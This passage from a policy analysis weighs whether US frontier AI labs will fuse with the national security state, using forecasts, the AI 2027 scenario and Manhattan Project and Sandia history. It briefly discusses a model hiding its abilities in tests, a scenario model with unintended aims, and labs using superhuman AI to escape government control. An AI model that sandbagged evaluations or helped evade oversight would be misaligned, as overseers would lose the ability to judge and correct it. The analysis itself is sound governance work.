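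Labs could also have capabilities that officials don't know about. Testing under the June executive order is voluntary, so a lab that kept its best model for its own research might never submit it. Complete secrecy would be difficult, because a big training run needs a vast amount of power, cloud companies can see it happening, and staff talk. Officials could learn from these signs that a model exists, but it would be much harder to learn how capable it is. If the model hid its abilities in tests, the lab might not know how capable it is either.

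### Could a lab resist?

Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports an October interview with Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. Michael endorsed export controls as a way to make companies cooperate. He said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model in June, and that the executive branch has many other tools, including the Justice Department.

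The tool worked quickly, but a government that depends on a lab's models can't take them away from everyone very often. Michael also cited past limits on exporting encryption, but that precedent counts partly against him because Washington relaxed most of those limits by 2000, after strong encryption had spread abroad and American companies had complained for years about losing sales.

Timing probably matters more than force. A lab can stay independent only if it becomes able to resist the state before officials notice and act. Suppose its models take over its research and, within three months, produce something the state can't control. A government that responded as fast as Washington did to Covid would act with weeks to spare, but one that responded as slowly as Washington did to uranium research would be two years late.

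Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, even without the lab's employees, since AI would by then be doing most of their work. Yet he also calls the government project inevitable, while admitting that officials might not understand what is happening until the decisive period has begun. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if a government that acts too late could lose to a lab, the project is inevitable only if the government acts in time.

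Even if a lab built a superhuman model quickly, the model would initially run in data centres that police can enter and power companies can disconnect. The lab would need a way to use its advantage, such as control of essential networks, before anyone shut the model down. The Cairo Review suggested in mid-2026 that models able to improve themselves might be less than a year away, but expected no single unmistakable moment like the first nuclear test. A gradual start would give officials more time, but would also make it easier to argue that nothing had changed.

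Labs can also resist more slowly, through political influence. They can fund candidates, hire former officials and threaten to build elsewhere. This should help them soften particular rules, but the government would still have power over them, because their allies can lose elections and their rivals lobby too. A lab with enough allies in the White House might not want independence, because it could gain more by helping to run the state's AI policy. That would be a route to fusion in which the company held the stronger position.

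Having several host countries would also complicate a merger. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI has plans for computing in Abu Dhabi. A lab could try to play one government off against another, but the new host would have its own courts and police, and the US government would still control the export of many of the chips. Aschenbrenner expects allies to join the American project, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work. Britain would then want a say in the decisions, which would make the merger harder to arrange than one with a single state.

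Resignations would do more to prevent fusion than to create an independent lab. The secure project Aschenbrenner describes would subject researchers to extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and some would resign rather than accept this. But losing them would constrain the government only while it needed human researchers, which may not be long if models do most of the research.

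### What do labs need that only a state can supply?

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would require a government project. He doubts that a private company could protect its weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it is plausible that the labs need help with security.

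But a lab can need the state's protection without needing the state as a partner. Police protect banks without choosing their borrowers, and intelligence agencies warn companies about hackers without joining their boards. Aschenbrenner could reply that serious protection would be far more intrusive, and he is probably right. Officials who control clearances can keep a researcher off a project or make it impossible for a chief executive to do the job, but they wouldn't necessarily decide what the lab trained or released.

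The leading labs have raised enough money to buy a lot of electricity, land and chips. The government mostly controls permission, so a lab that can outbid other buyers for a power station still needs approval for a transmission line. The Cairo Review also lists permits, public contracts and access to foreign markets among the things labs want from Washington.

Accepting the government's help can also drive away a lab's customers. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported in July that American companies were turning to cheaper Chinese models as the administration was blocking access to some of the best American ones. The Cairo Review predicts that more foreign buyers will choose open Chinese models if Washington can interrupt access to American ones without warning. A lab therefore has a commercial reason to accept no more government help than it needs.

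Legal cover may be the hardest thing to replace. Labs that think they are all moving too fast can't safely agree to slow down, because competitors who restrict output together may break antitrust law. Each lab also worries that the others would cheat. Only a government can bind all of them or give them permission to coordinate. But it could do so through an antitrust exemption and a common set of rules, without merging with the labs.

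### Ruling out independence isn't enough

The first four premises are that AI matters enormously, that officials know it, that they can coerce the labs, and that the labs depend on them. If all four are true, labs probably won't become de facto sovereigns. But they won't necessarily merge with the national security state, because a state with that much power over a company could also leave it in private hands and regulate it.

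Fusion, as defined earlier, requires the state to take or share at least three of the five rights over training, weights, release, permitted uses and leadership. The premises make some state influence over weights and release quite likely, but they give much less reason to expect it over training and leadership. Fusion also requires that neither side can easily leave, and the premises show only that the lab can't. If four labs have similar models, the Pentagon can drop one and buy from the others.

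The state would have similarly few options if one lab moved far ahead of the rest, but that lab would also have its best chance of staying independent. A large lead therefore makes both fusion and corporate independence more likely, while a close race favours regulation. The size of the lead seems a better guide to the outcome than any general claim about the power of states.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the missing step matters. If each of the four premises has an 85% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, then all four hold about 52% of the time. If governments in that position chose fusion half the time and regulation the other half, this argument would make fusion about 26% likely. The total probability could be higher, because fusion could come about in other ways, perhaps because a president simply wanted it. Still, someone can find each premise convincing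 and reasonably bet against the conclusion.

Aschenbrenner thinks regulation might suit slower progress, but that managing superintelligence would be "more like fighting a war". In his scenario, officials would have to decide within days whether to delay a training run, based on ambiguous safety data and while receiving reports that China had stolen the weights. A rule-making process that takes years would be useless for such decisions.

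That is a good objection to slow regulation, but the June export letter took effect within hours. So an emergency power to stop a lab might be enough in a crisis, at least if the lab cooperated. It would be less useful if officials wanted the lab to build something.

Bureaucracy gives officials a further reason to hold back. A joint project would have to get security clearances for its staff, satisfy auditors and settle disputes between agencies. If officials believe that a few months' lead could decide a war, they should worry about losing those months to these delays. Even Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would be competent, though he thinks start-ups would be worse.

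### Private labs as strategic infrastructure

The Cairo Review instead predicts that the leading American labs will stay in private hands but operate increasingly like "regulated strategic infrastructure", much as defence contractors do. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution that no one could resolve quickly. The labs are also tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and millions of customers' businesses.

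The Cairo Review's forecast is closer to Aschenbrenner's than it looks, since both use the defence industry as a model. They differ mainly on whether several labs keep competing and choosing their own research, or merge into one project with a common site and mission. The Cairo Review's version could turn out to be either regulation or fusion, depending on how many decisions the labs share with officials.

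Some labs are asking for a version of this. 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* describes a draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also require independent safety assessments at least twice a year. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body. Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg oppose such regulation as a burden on newer developers. Michael is also suspicious, and describes companies that ask the government to stop them so that rivals don't get there first.

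The Cairo Review's four triggers could push Washington past this arrangement. By late 2026 the first three had happened in part:

| Trigger | What would count | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A recognised capability threshold | A model that finds unknown software flaws, makes biological weapons much easier to build, or does long research projects alone | Mythos passed it for hacking, and Anthropic itself judged general release unsafe |
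| Loss of visibility | Officials learn too late about a training run, a jump in ability or a release, or can't evaluate it themselves | A near miss, since Amazon reportedly had to tell them about the way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Military dependence | Frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics | Strong at the NSA, weaker at the Pentagon, which replaced Claude |
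| A shock from abroad | A Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole through foreign data centres, or proof that a rival has joined frontier models to its military in a threatening way | No clear case in public |

Washington responded to the first three triggers with a voluntary testing scheme, a temporary export restriction and a nonbinding accord. This favours the Cairo Review's forecast, because officials had reasons to go further and didn't. The evidence is limited, since none of the triggers has fully occurred and the most frightening one hasn't occurred at all. A Chinese lab overtaking its American rivals would be a much stronger test of the forecast than Mythos was.

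### What Altman and Karp expect

Soon after OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement, Sam Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", and said he had long thought so. He added that nationalization didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory", but that a close partnership with governments was very important, according to Slashdot.

In October Altman described three endgames to his staff, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported. The first is an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would enforce safety standards. The second, which he named after Demis Hassabis, would in effect merge the main labs, or pool what they produce, in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would supply new models to cooperating countries. In the third, a company whose AI can improve itself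 uses the resulting wealth to take away every rival's computing power and "melts everyone else's GPUs".

龙 reports that Altman favours the international body and called the last outcome obviously bad. He also said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for, and that it couldn't let its competitors gain on it in the meantime. None of the three is the American defence project that Aschenbrenner predicted. The merged institution comes closest, but it would answer to several countries.

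These views suit OpenAI's interests. An international regulator would restrict its rivals while leaving it in business. A partnership with Washington could bring contracts and perhaps finance to a company that, according to Lichtenberg, expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Altman may be sincere, but his warmth towards government is weak evidence that he expects to hand over control.

In June, Alex Karp of Palantir made a much bolder forecast, predicting full nationalization within two years and saying that Sanders's demand for 50% would soon look modest (The Next Web, *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, 2026). He claimed to have been warning other chief executives privately for six months. In March he had told a technology conference that companies were inviting nationalization if they planned to take everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military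 (Fortune, 2026).

Karp heads Palantir, a defence contractor valued at roughly $325 billion (Fore, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts*). Palantir builds military products on other companies' models, so it benefits if labs accept the Pentagon's terms, and a warning that refusal leads to nationalization presses them to accept. Karp also has commercial reasons to criticise the labs. In a July television interview, he accused them of charging too much and neglecting their biggest business customers. He hasn't explained what nationalization would do to Palantir.

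Karp's forecast also relies on a different cause from Aschenbrenner's. Karp thinks voters will turn on the labs because of lost jobs, with the military quarrel making things worse. Those voters might well demand a public fund that owned the companies and paid dividends, but they would have little reason to demand that the NSA help decide what to train. So even if Karp is right about nationalization, that would not support the forecast that the labs will fuse with the national security state.

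### What would a lab need in order to escape?

To become a de facto sovereign, a lab would have to gain a large lead before officials understood it, and use that lead to become able to withstand a government cutting its electricity, freezing its bank accounts or arresting its chief executive. It would also need chips that no hostile government could switch off, its own defences against foreign spies, and either enough loyal staff or AI good enough to replace them. A lab that secretly automated its research might meet a few of these conditions at once. It seems unlikely that a lab would meet all of them before any government reacted, though less unlikely than it did in 2024.

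Staying out of a merger would be much easier. The lab would need competitors good enough that the military could buy elsewhere, courts that still restrain officials, and a regulator able to reassure the public. It would also have to accept inspections and occasional orders to stop. Most of these conditions roughly held in the United States in late 2026, but a mixture of voluntary promises and emergency powers stood in for the regulator. A lab could lose this protection without doing anything wrong, for example if its competitors fell behind, leaving the Pentagon no other supplier.

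## What expert forecasts and historical base rates say

Several groups have estimated how likely the US government is to lead or control advanced AI, and most of their figures fall between 10% and 40%. Their questions differ so much that one person could consistently answer 11% to one and 34% to another, so the similar figures don't necessarily mean that the forecasters agree.

### A workshop with eleven participants

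The most careful estimate comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its report *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and the public sector divisions of two major AI companies.

The organisers used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants made their own forecasts and gave reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. After looking at historical data and discussing their disagreements, they gave final figures without having to reach a consensus, and the organisers averaged them.

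The organisers found most definitions of advanced AI too vague to forecast, so they chose a milestone they called AIR-10. An AIR-10 system makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. In principle, one could test this by giving some teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results blind.

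A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether and when to start and stop developing the model, acquired the finished model, and was free to use it. This definition excluded cases where a president could halt a company's training run but never received the model, and cases where a law made companies hand over finished models but gave officials no say over training.

Assuming that someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 system by the end of 2035, participants gave an average chance of 34% that such a project would build it. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The experts may know more about what the government can do, or they may overrate the kinds of institutions they have worked in. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the estimate of an ideal, fully informed forecaster, which on average ran from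 11% to 61%.

| Route to a government-led AIR-10 | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% | The government avoids picking a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Single private contractor | 9% | Labs already want to build it and would welcome money and legal protection | Congress may be slow to pay |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Its laboratories are far behind in staff and compute |
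| Company nationalized midway | 4% | A disaster could demand fast action | Officials may not see what a training run will produce until it ends |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival could make a breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build it |

The consortium, contractor and compulsion routes account for 26 of the 34 percentage points, and private companies can still do the work under all three. These participants therefore thought the government was much more likely to direct private labs than to take one over.

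They also gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if it happened. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of the project happening gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control. The same calculation gives about 21% for the experts, who put the chance of such control at 53% if the project happened, and 11% for the forecasters, who put it at 40%.

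Lab–state fusion seems likelier than that 16%, at least under the workshop's assumption about where and when AIR-10 arrives. Most of the remaining 18 percentage points would go to civilian departments, and the Department of Energy is the most likely of these. It works on nuclear weapons, so a project there could easily serve the national security state. The workshop also excluded looser arrangements in which a company starts its own training runs but shares later decisions with officials.

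The historical data pointed higher than the participants did. The organisers had collected 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups and worked out how often the government led the project:

| Group of past innovations | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
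| General-purpose technologies, such as the computer | 40% |
| Earlier AI systems | 23% |

Weighting the groups equally gave an estimate of 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts slightly because of this data. Four expected the government to leave development to the private sector, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before officials could organise a project. Three thought the government would more likely acquire a system after a company had built it.

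The discussion changed few minds, and participants' first forecasts closely predicted their final ones. With only eleven participants, one very confident person could move the average by several points. The 34% figure is a useful summary of informed opinion, but it should not be treated as a measurement.

### How often Washington has controlled a new technology

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* calculates one from 27.5 important technologies developed between 1886 and 2023. Some cases count as fractions because several parties shared the work. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways had collected the cases, which range from the computer to the first synthetic virus. The study defines control as the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology's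 first success.

| Cases | Under US government control | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 2.33 | 12 | 19% |
| High-cost, equivalent to over $1 billion today | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Lower-cost | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

Frontier AI is very expensive, so the study also tries counting each high-cost case three times. This gives (3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5), or about 31%. The choice of three is a judgement, but it hardly affects the result, since counting those cases ten times would give only 35%.

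How individual cases are classified matters much more, because with only eight expensive technologies, reclassifying one would change the 38% figure to 25% or 50%. The comparison between war and peace is also weak. It mostly compares the years from the First World War to the end of the Cold War with the years before and after, and other features of the mid-twentieth century could explain the difference.

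A commenter objected to how the study decided who controlled each technology. It counted the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers invented it privately, even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were working for the government during the Second World War. It also gave the government no credit for decoding the human genome, a project the government had started and largely funded. The commenter argued that, by the same logic, AI could never count as government-controlled, because academics invented neural networks decades ago. The study's author replied that nobody knows which stage of AGI development will be crucial, so a mixture of early and late stages is reasonable.

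That reply justifies some inconsistency, but the aeroplane is still a serious problem for anyone using the 28% to predict fusion. A private company can invent something that the state later directs. If AI follows that pattern, an independent lab could build the first AGI and fusion could happen afterwards, which this base rate would miss.

The workshop's data also covered only technologies developed in the United States, and its 34% applies only if AIR-10 is developed there too. The study's 28% has no such condition, so technologies controlled by foreign companies or governments lower it.

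The 28% should also be used carefully for fusion because partnerships between companies and the state may look common or rare in the historical record depending on who coded the data. The study found that contractors completed only about 22% of the government-controlled technologies, or 6% of all the technologies in the data, but it counted people on the Manhattan Project as government employees even if they had other affiliations. In the workshop's data, consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led project.

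### Forecasting sites

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of events into a single estimate. In 2025, its estimate for *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) was a 20% chance that the government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. Other questions on the site are about who will develop the first AGI. Anthony (2020), a user, posted a question on when, if ever, someone will launch a project towards AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes.

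| Metaculus question | 2025 | Latest figure found |
|---|---|---|
| US government control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% (82 forecasters) | 23% in June 2026 (111 forecasters) |
| First AGI group is part of a government project | 11.2% (94 forecasters) | 11% in October 2026 (97 forecasters) |
| Date of a Manhattan or Apollo-style project towards AGI | 22 November 2027 (89 forecasters) | 19 February 2028 (91 forecasters) |

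The 23% and the 11% are compatible. The 23% covers control of any American AI company, even one far from the frontier. The 11% covers only a government project reaching AGI first, but in any country. In October 2026, Metaculus also gave an 87% chance that the first group to reach AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation. A company working inside a government project, the case most like a merger between a lab and the state, might count as both a government project and part of a for-profit corporation.

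The 11% has barely moved since October 2024, when Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) showed 10% from 90 forecasters. Only three people joined the question between the 2025 and 2026 figures, so many of the forecasts may be too old to reflect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic or the June export controls. The question about a Manhattan-style project shows clearer neglect, because in October 2026 its range of likely dates still began on 10 July 2026, more than three months in the past.

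Prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, were higher. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company* gives a price of 37% on 18 March 2026 for the government taking "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. Octagon AI later recorded 40%, after the price had fallen nine points and recovered within days in April. Only 419 contracts had traded, each worth at most a dollar, so one modest bet could have caused those swings.

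The Kalshi question also allows one more year than the Metaculus one. If the risk is constant over time, the June 2026 forecast of 23% by the end of 2028 would rise to about 31% by the end of 2029. The extra year could therefore explain around half the gap between the two sites.

Estimates of the chance of nationalization can depend heavily on how the term is defined. In a small play-money market, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, traders put the chance of "soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company by 2030 at 78%, and of "hard nationalization" at 47%. About a dozen people took part, so neither figure deserves much weight, but the companies and deadline were the same for both, so the 31-point gap comes from the definition alone.

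### How lab and state draw together in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scenario that includes a merger, but gives no probability for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the scenario as their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their fictional company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

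In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain shows the US government a model that is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans. Someone in the administration suggests nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers oppose it, and he only adds security requirements to its Pentagon contract. After China steals the model's weights, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The company's researchers soon need security clearances to work on its models.

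Later in 2027, a whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's newest model has aims its makers didn't intend. The government responds by creating a committee of officials and company leaders to manage the company. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The story then splits into two endings. In the one where the company slows down, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of the computing power of its main American rivals.

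The joint committee amounts to fusion as defined earlier, and it doesn't require nationalizing the company. Officials share the main decisions about training, release and use, and neither side can easily leave, because no other company matches OpenBrain and the government could shut OpenBrain down. The whole sequence is less likely than any one of its steps, though the account is easy to believe because each step is a response to a specific scare.

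In the story, OpenBrain cultivates officials from the start, whereas in the real events of 2026 the government often acted against a lab's wishes. The Pentagon could also replace Anthropic, so it needed a joint committee less than the government in the story did.

In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that when they published, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and their median estimates were somewhat later. The note did not change their account of how the government and the company come together.

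In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario in July, they emphasised that it was a recommendation and not a prediction. It is therefore a plan for avoiding the outcome in *AI 2027*, and not evidence that they now think a merger of lab and state is less likely.

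### Comparing fusion with corporate independence

None of these forecasts covers whether a lab is more likely to merge with a state or to escape its control. The closest to a forecast of escape is a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024) on whether an AI company will be a military power five years after AGI. In November 2025, 59 forecasters put the probability at 6%. On a related question, 70 forecasters also gave a 6% probability that one AI company would dominate the world economy by five years after AGI.

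That 6% and the workshop's 34% come from different questions, so they don't show that fusion is nearly six times as likely as corporate independence. The 6% concerns the world five years after AGI, while the 34% concerns who builds an earlier system in the United States. Military power is also an imperfect measure of independence, since an AI company could gain it by merging with a state, and a lab could escape a government's control without an army. A proper comparison would require asking the same people to divide 100% between fusion, independence and ordinary regulation, with one deadline and one set of definitions.

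No group that forecast a government-led project or a government-built AGI thought it more likely than not. That is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's view that such a project is inevitable, although a government project could also begin after a private lab had built the first AGI. Forecasters also gave low probabilities to company armies and economic domination, which lends little support to predictions of corporate sovereignty. Much of the remaining probability presumably belongs to private labs under some state supervision.

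### What 2026 changes

No known event in the United States by early December 2026 would meet the workshop's definition of a government-led project. The June export controls gave officials a say over finished models, but not over whether Anthropic started or stopped training them. The NSA reportedly got access to Mythos after Anthropic had built it, much as three workshop participants had expected the government to acquire advanced AI.

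After June 2026, it seems more likely than it did in 2025 that officials will share some decisions about frontier models, much as *Soft Nationalization* predicted. That supports the loose forecast. The strict forecast requires the government to take charge of a frontier training run, and another year has passed without that happening. If AIR-10 is only a year or two away, a consortium would need to be forming now, and the workshop's 34% looks somewhat too high.

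The workshop's participants could not take Mythos into account. It gave officials a reason to care about frontier models before any lab had announced an AIR-10 system, which partly addresses the participants' worry that the milestone would pass unnoticed. A government order to start, stop or redirect a particular training run would be much stronger evidence for the 34% figure than another restriction on a model's release.

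## Whether the government or the lab would dominate a merged project

If a president put officials in charge of a merged AI project, they would have formal authority to make decisions but not necessarily practical control, which also requires understanding the choices and getting people to carry out the decisions. An official might have the right to approve each training run but have nobody to ask about its risks except the lab that wants to start it.

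### The problem of directing an expert

The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of directing someone who knows more than you do and has different aims. A homeowner (the principal) who hires a builder (the agent) may not know whether the roof needs replacing, and can't see what the builder does behind the plaster. The homeowner can pay a surveyor, hold back some payment until the work is finished, or get a second quote.

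To control a lab, a government can test its work, withhold payment, or seek a competing offer, but the first two work badly. Government testers need the lab's help to understand a new model, and withholding payment puts little pressure on a company that earns as much elsewhere as Anthropic does. The remaining option is a competing offer, which the Pentagon could get from OpenAI when it broke with Anthropic.

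The government and the lab can have different aims even if both want the project to succeed. A former OpenAI researcher quoted in *America's Superintelligence Project* guessed that the company's leaders tolerated weak security because the government would at most punish them lightly, while they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. The researcher admitted having no direct knowledge of their thinking. Still, labs do have this incentive, because a theft of model weights harms the whole country, while the delay from better security falls on the lab alone.

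A merged project would also have a second principal–agent problem inside the first, because the lab has to direct its own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software. Engineers who mostly review such work may understand it less well than if they had written it. When an official asks the lab a question, its staff could therefore pass on a model's answer that they can't fully check.

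### What each side can withhold

The state's main advantages are force, law, money and secrecy. Officials can stop a release within hours, and if a company ignored them, the police could enter its data centres. Money gives the state less influence over a rich lab, though it would matter more if the government paid for the computers. Secrecy lets officials choose who takes part by granting or refusing security clearances.

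Secrecy can also help the lab, because each restriction on who may see a model leaves fewer outsiders who could tell officials that the lab is wrong about the model.

The lab has the staff who built the model, their knowledge of it, and usually the weights. Its AI systems also do a growing share of the research. If the lab holds the only copy of the weights, the state can halt the project but can't continue it alone. Officials would find it hard to carry out a threat to halt the project if they believed they were in a close race with China.

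These advantages will change in value once models can replace researchers who resign, because whoever has the weights and enough compute will be able to continue without those researchers. That would favour the state if an agency held a copy of the model on its own machines, and the lab's executives if it didn't.

### An illustrative bargain

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show how much depends on each side's alternatives. Suppose a state and a lab can produce something worth 100 by working together. Each also has an outside option, which is what it could get without the other. Economists often assume that each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus, the extra value that the deal creates.

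At first the state's outside option is worth 20, because the other available models are much worse. The lab's is worth 40, because the lab can sell to businesses. Subtracting both from the total of 100 leaves a surplus of 40, which the two sides split equally. The state ends up with 40 and the lab with 60.

Now suppose a rival lab catches up, raising the state's outside option to 60. The state has also blacklisted the first lab, which scares off some customers and cuts that lab's outside option to 10. The surplus is now 30, so the state gets 75 and the lab 25.

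Merging all the labs would remove the rival that gave the state a good alternative. If the state's outside option fell to 10, and the merged lab's was also 10 because officials still restricted its other business, the surplus would be 80 and each side would get 50.

| Situation | State's outside option | Lab's outside option | State gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab is well ahead | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
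| The state has a rival lab and has blacklisted the first | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| All labs merge, with their other business restricted | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| All labs merge and keep their other customers | 10 | 40 | 35 | 65 |

Officials might accept this anyway. If pooling the labs' chips and researchers raised the joint value from 100 to 150, and both outside options were 10, the state and the lab would each get 75. The state would get as much as it did when it could play one lab off against another, so it might not notice that the lab's share had tripled.

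Sometimes no bargain is possible. If the outside options were worth 60 and 50, they would total more than the 100 available from a deal, and both sides would do better apart. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic looks rather like this.

The calculation assumes that the two sides can divide power like money, but often they can't, since nobody can hold 40% of a decision to release a model. It also assumes that both sides know what they would get without a deal, when the lab may know much more than the state about how good its next model will be. Finally, it ignores that a state can deliberately worsen a lab's outside option. A lab has few ways to do the same to a state, though it could hire the best researchers away from rival labs that the state might use instead. Judge Lin's rulings reduced this imbalance by protecting most of Anthropic's other business.

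### The Army and its contractors

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a state taking command of a technology. Scientists dominated the American work on the bomb until 1942, when the Army took over engineering, procurement and the choice of sites. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*, an official history, describes the scientists as playing "a supporting role" from then on. That September, the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the project. A committee oversaw the work, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and the government's wartime science office.

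Groves had several alternatives at most stages. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders couldn't tell which of four ways of producing bomb material would work best, so they pursued all four, and the teams competed hard. That November, Groves's side cancelled the centrifuge method after Westinghouse failed to make its model run reliably. The Chicago scientists who had developed the nuclear reactor were disappointed to learn that a private company would build and run the production plants.

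The chemical company DuPont took that job reluctantly. It told Groves that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont's president agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt. The company had earned a reputation as a war profiteer in the First World War, so it insisted on a fee of one dollar and on giving the government all the patents.

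Even so, Groves relied on the people he was directing. In autumn 1942 he learned that the physicist Arthur Compton was building the first experimental reactor under the stands of a stadium in Chicago, without telling him or the project's scientific committee. Groves took several days to satisfy himself that it wouldn't endanger the city, and he did so with advice from a group of scientists that included two of the project's leaders. The reactor ran successfully on 2 December.

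Groves also appointed a committee to review the rival methods. Three of its four members came from DuPont. It recommended only a small plant for the electromagnetic method, which the physicist Ernest Lawrence championed. The following summer, after new estimates showed that a bomb would need three times as much material, Lawrence persuaded Groves to double the size of the electromagnetic complex. Lawrence may have been right, but the expansion also benefited his own programme, and Groves couldn't easily separate the merits of the advice from Lawrence's interest in it.

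The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* shows how equipment was formally chosen for the plutonium plant in Washington State. The contractor recommended the equipment, the University of Chicago agreed, and the government accepted. An official could refuse in a crisis, but ordinarily the experts effectively made the decision.

Groves could still dominate the project because the government owned the plants, paid for everything and was the only customer. No company had a private plutonium business to return to. None of this is true of a frontier lab in late 2026. The closest equivalent would be a project in which the government owned the data centres and held the model weights.

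### How Bell ran a nuclear weapons laboratory

After the war the government kept this arrangement, in which it owns a laboratory or factory and a contractor runs it. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes a similar plan for the national laboratories, in which the government would keep title to the buildings and universities would take part in the research. The best-documented bargain over such a laboratory concerns Sandia in New Mexico, which engineers nuclear weapons.

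In 1949 the University of California wanted to stop managing the Sandia laboratory. President Truman wrote to AT&T, the telephone company, and asked it to take over as a service "in the national interest". *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) is a history based on the laboratory's archives. Sandia published it, and it is generous to both the government and AT&T, but it shows clearly what each wanted.

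AT&T offered to run Sandia without a fee or profit. General James McCormack of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear weapons, wanted to pay a fee so that the Commission could criticise the operation and "make AT&T pay for blunders". AT&T's negotiator refused. In return for taking no fee, he wanted the freedom to run the lab by "good industrial practices", without detailed rules on costs. He got those terms, and the government lost a way to punish the company.

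The contract also made the government responsible for harm to third parties, even if the contractor's negligence caused it. Without this protection, no company was likely to have accepted the risks of making nuclear weapons. But it removed a reason for the contractor to be careful. A lab in a merged AI project would probably ask for the same protection.

The government could also put pressure on AT&T. Four months before Truman's letter, the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, asked for assurances that running Sandia wouldn't count against the company in court. After a meeting, he recorded his impression that the government did not plan to press the suit, but the Justice Department refused to postpone it. The suit did not move forward until 1951. In 1956, AT&T had to accept strict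 regulation but kept Western Electric. An agency that depends on a contractor has reason to defend it from the rest of the government, and Furman adds that the Defense Department became AT&T's ally in its later antitrust battles.

Despite AT&T's freedom in running Sandia, the government could replace it without losing the laboratory. Sandia had 1,742 employees when the new operating company took over in November 1949, and only 14 of them had come from the Bell System. By 1987 it had 8,200 employees, 13 of them from AT&T. The government owned the buildings and decided what happened to inventions, while the operating company owned little except a $1,000 savings bond. In 1993 the contract passed to Martin Marietta, and the work continued. The government had also changed operators at Hanford, where General Electric took over from DuPont, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

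Replacing the contractor doesn't solve the problem of expertise, because officials who outsource work for long enough may no longer know how to judge it. In 1962, President Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, oversaw a report to him on research contracts, which warned that the government needed enough technical skill of its own to keep outside advice from becoming the actual decision. Jody Freeman and Martha Minow's collection *Government by Contract* (2009) raises the same concern about contractors throughout the American government.

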